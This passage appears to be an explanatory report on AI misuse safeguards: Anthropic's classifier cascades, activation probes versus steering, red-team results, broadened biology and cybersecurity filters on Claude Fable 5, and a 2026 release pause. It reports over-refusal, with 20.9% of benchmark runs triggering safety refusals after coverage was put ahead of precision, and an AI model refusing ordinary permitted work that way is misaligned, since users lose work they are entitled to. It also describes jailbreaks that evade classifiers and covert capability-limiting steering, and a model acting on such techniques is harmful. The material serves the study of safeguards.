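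The complete system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the complete system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. This fits the earlier figures, since 3.5% of the first version's 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000 requests, comes from a month-long shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on December 1, 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system evaluates real traffic without affecting what users see. Some of the flagged requests may have been genuine attempts to get weapons help, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower.

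Anthropic compares this refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first version and calls it an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the apparent improvement did not come from the new architecture. The 0.38% was also an uncertain estimate from a small sample. The new system refused slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the first cascade, and its main advantages are that it needs less computation and resists attacks better.

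### What red-teamers found

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the complete system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

This is a strong result, but the number of vulnerabilities is too small for a precise comparison. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

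Participants in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Equally determined experts may find one for the complete system. Even then, the attacker might get worse help than the unguarded model could give. Two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues examined reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. They warn that other attacks may weaken the model less.

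### Why read activations but block text?

The probe could in principle trigger a steering vector instead of a second classifier. One reason to block the text is that blocking, like a fixed refusal message, always works once the system has flagged an answer, while a refusal vector does not always work.

False alarms are another reason not to steer every time the probe escalates. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the complete system flagged only 0.05%, so about 109 of every 110 escalations did not lead to a refusal. If every escalation had triggered steering instead, about one answer in 18 would have come from an altered model. An operator could avoid this by raising the probe's threshold, but would then miss some attacks. The operator could also wait for the second classifier to confirm the alarm before steering, but could then just block the answer.

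Reading activations also makes testing easier. The system changes only the answers it flags, so the operator has to test the classifiers for misses and false alarms but does not have to recertify the whole model, as it would after adding a steering vector.

The design therefore suggests that activations can be good evidence of harm even where changing them doesn't reliably prevent it. Probes need access to the model's internals, and a new model generally needs a new probe. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output, though Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks did move the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. Combining the probe with a classifier that reads the text gives some protection if an attack fools one of them.

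Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the classifiers' scores when selecting tokens, a form of guided decoding. This might keep the harmless part of an answer that the current system would cut off, but it would also bring back the problem of altering answers that were already safe.

### Wider filters for a more capable model

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the release, explains that the two have the same weights but Fable has extra classifiers for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the software sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Developers who use the model through their own software get a refusal with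 a reason by default, but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

Anthropic added the biology classifiers because the model had become more useful to people who might build weapons. It treats Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but said this judgment was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

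Wider filters catch more legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos. The refusal rate is not comparable with the 0.05% for weapons classifiers, because the test is not ordinary traffic and Fable's filters also cover cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

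Anthropic then both tightened and loosened the filters. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls in over 99% of cases. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. An operator can make such changes to separate classifiers without retraining the main model.

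OpenAI also filters in stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

### Steering as a safeguard in a product

At least one major developer has listed steering among the safeguards for a commercial product, though not to block weapons-related answers. The original system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 described measures to limit the model's help with building advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage, which lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and affected users would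 get a weaker answer without being told.

The passage does not establish how much steering contributed to this, or whether it worked well. The aim was also unusual, because steering was meant to make the model less effective. Most operators want steering to change one behavior without affecting the quality of the answer. A loss of capability is normally a side effect, but here it would have been the intended result.

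Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company apologized and replaced the hidden measures with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can test a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target hidden measures more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false alarms.

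Anthropic withdrew the measures because they were secret, so the episode is weak evidence against steering itself. The revised system card does report that early prototypes, which changed the model's capabilities while it ran, caused repeated failures in its reasoning. But the card does not attribute these failures to steering in particular, and prompt changes or fine-tuning could have caused them.

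Anthropic also uses steering in tests. For example, it steered Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded to see how the model's behavior changed. Side effects matter less there because no customer relies on the answers. Other companies may steer their products without announcing it, and even Anthropic disclosed its plan in only one paragraph of a 319-page document.

### The November 2026 release pause

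Anthropic still relies on classifiers to make its strongest models available to the public. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, explains that biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the reason, which was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

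This pause is separate from a training delay that Amodei announced at the same time. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. The release pause has no fixed length because it depends on the classifiers.

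*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced both decisions, argues that the risk of someone using AI to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The system cards help explain why the required standard is rising. In September, Anthropic again judged that its latest model, Mythos 5.1, could not replace the experts needed for novel weapons, but held this view "with some uncertainty". It released the public version with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Each dangerous answer that a classifier misses can do more harm when the model is more capable, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next.
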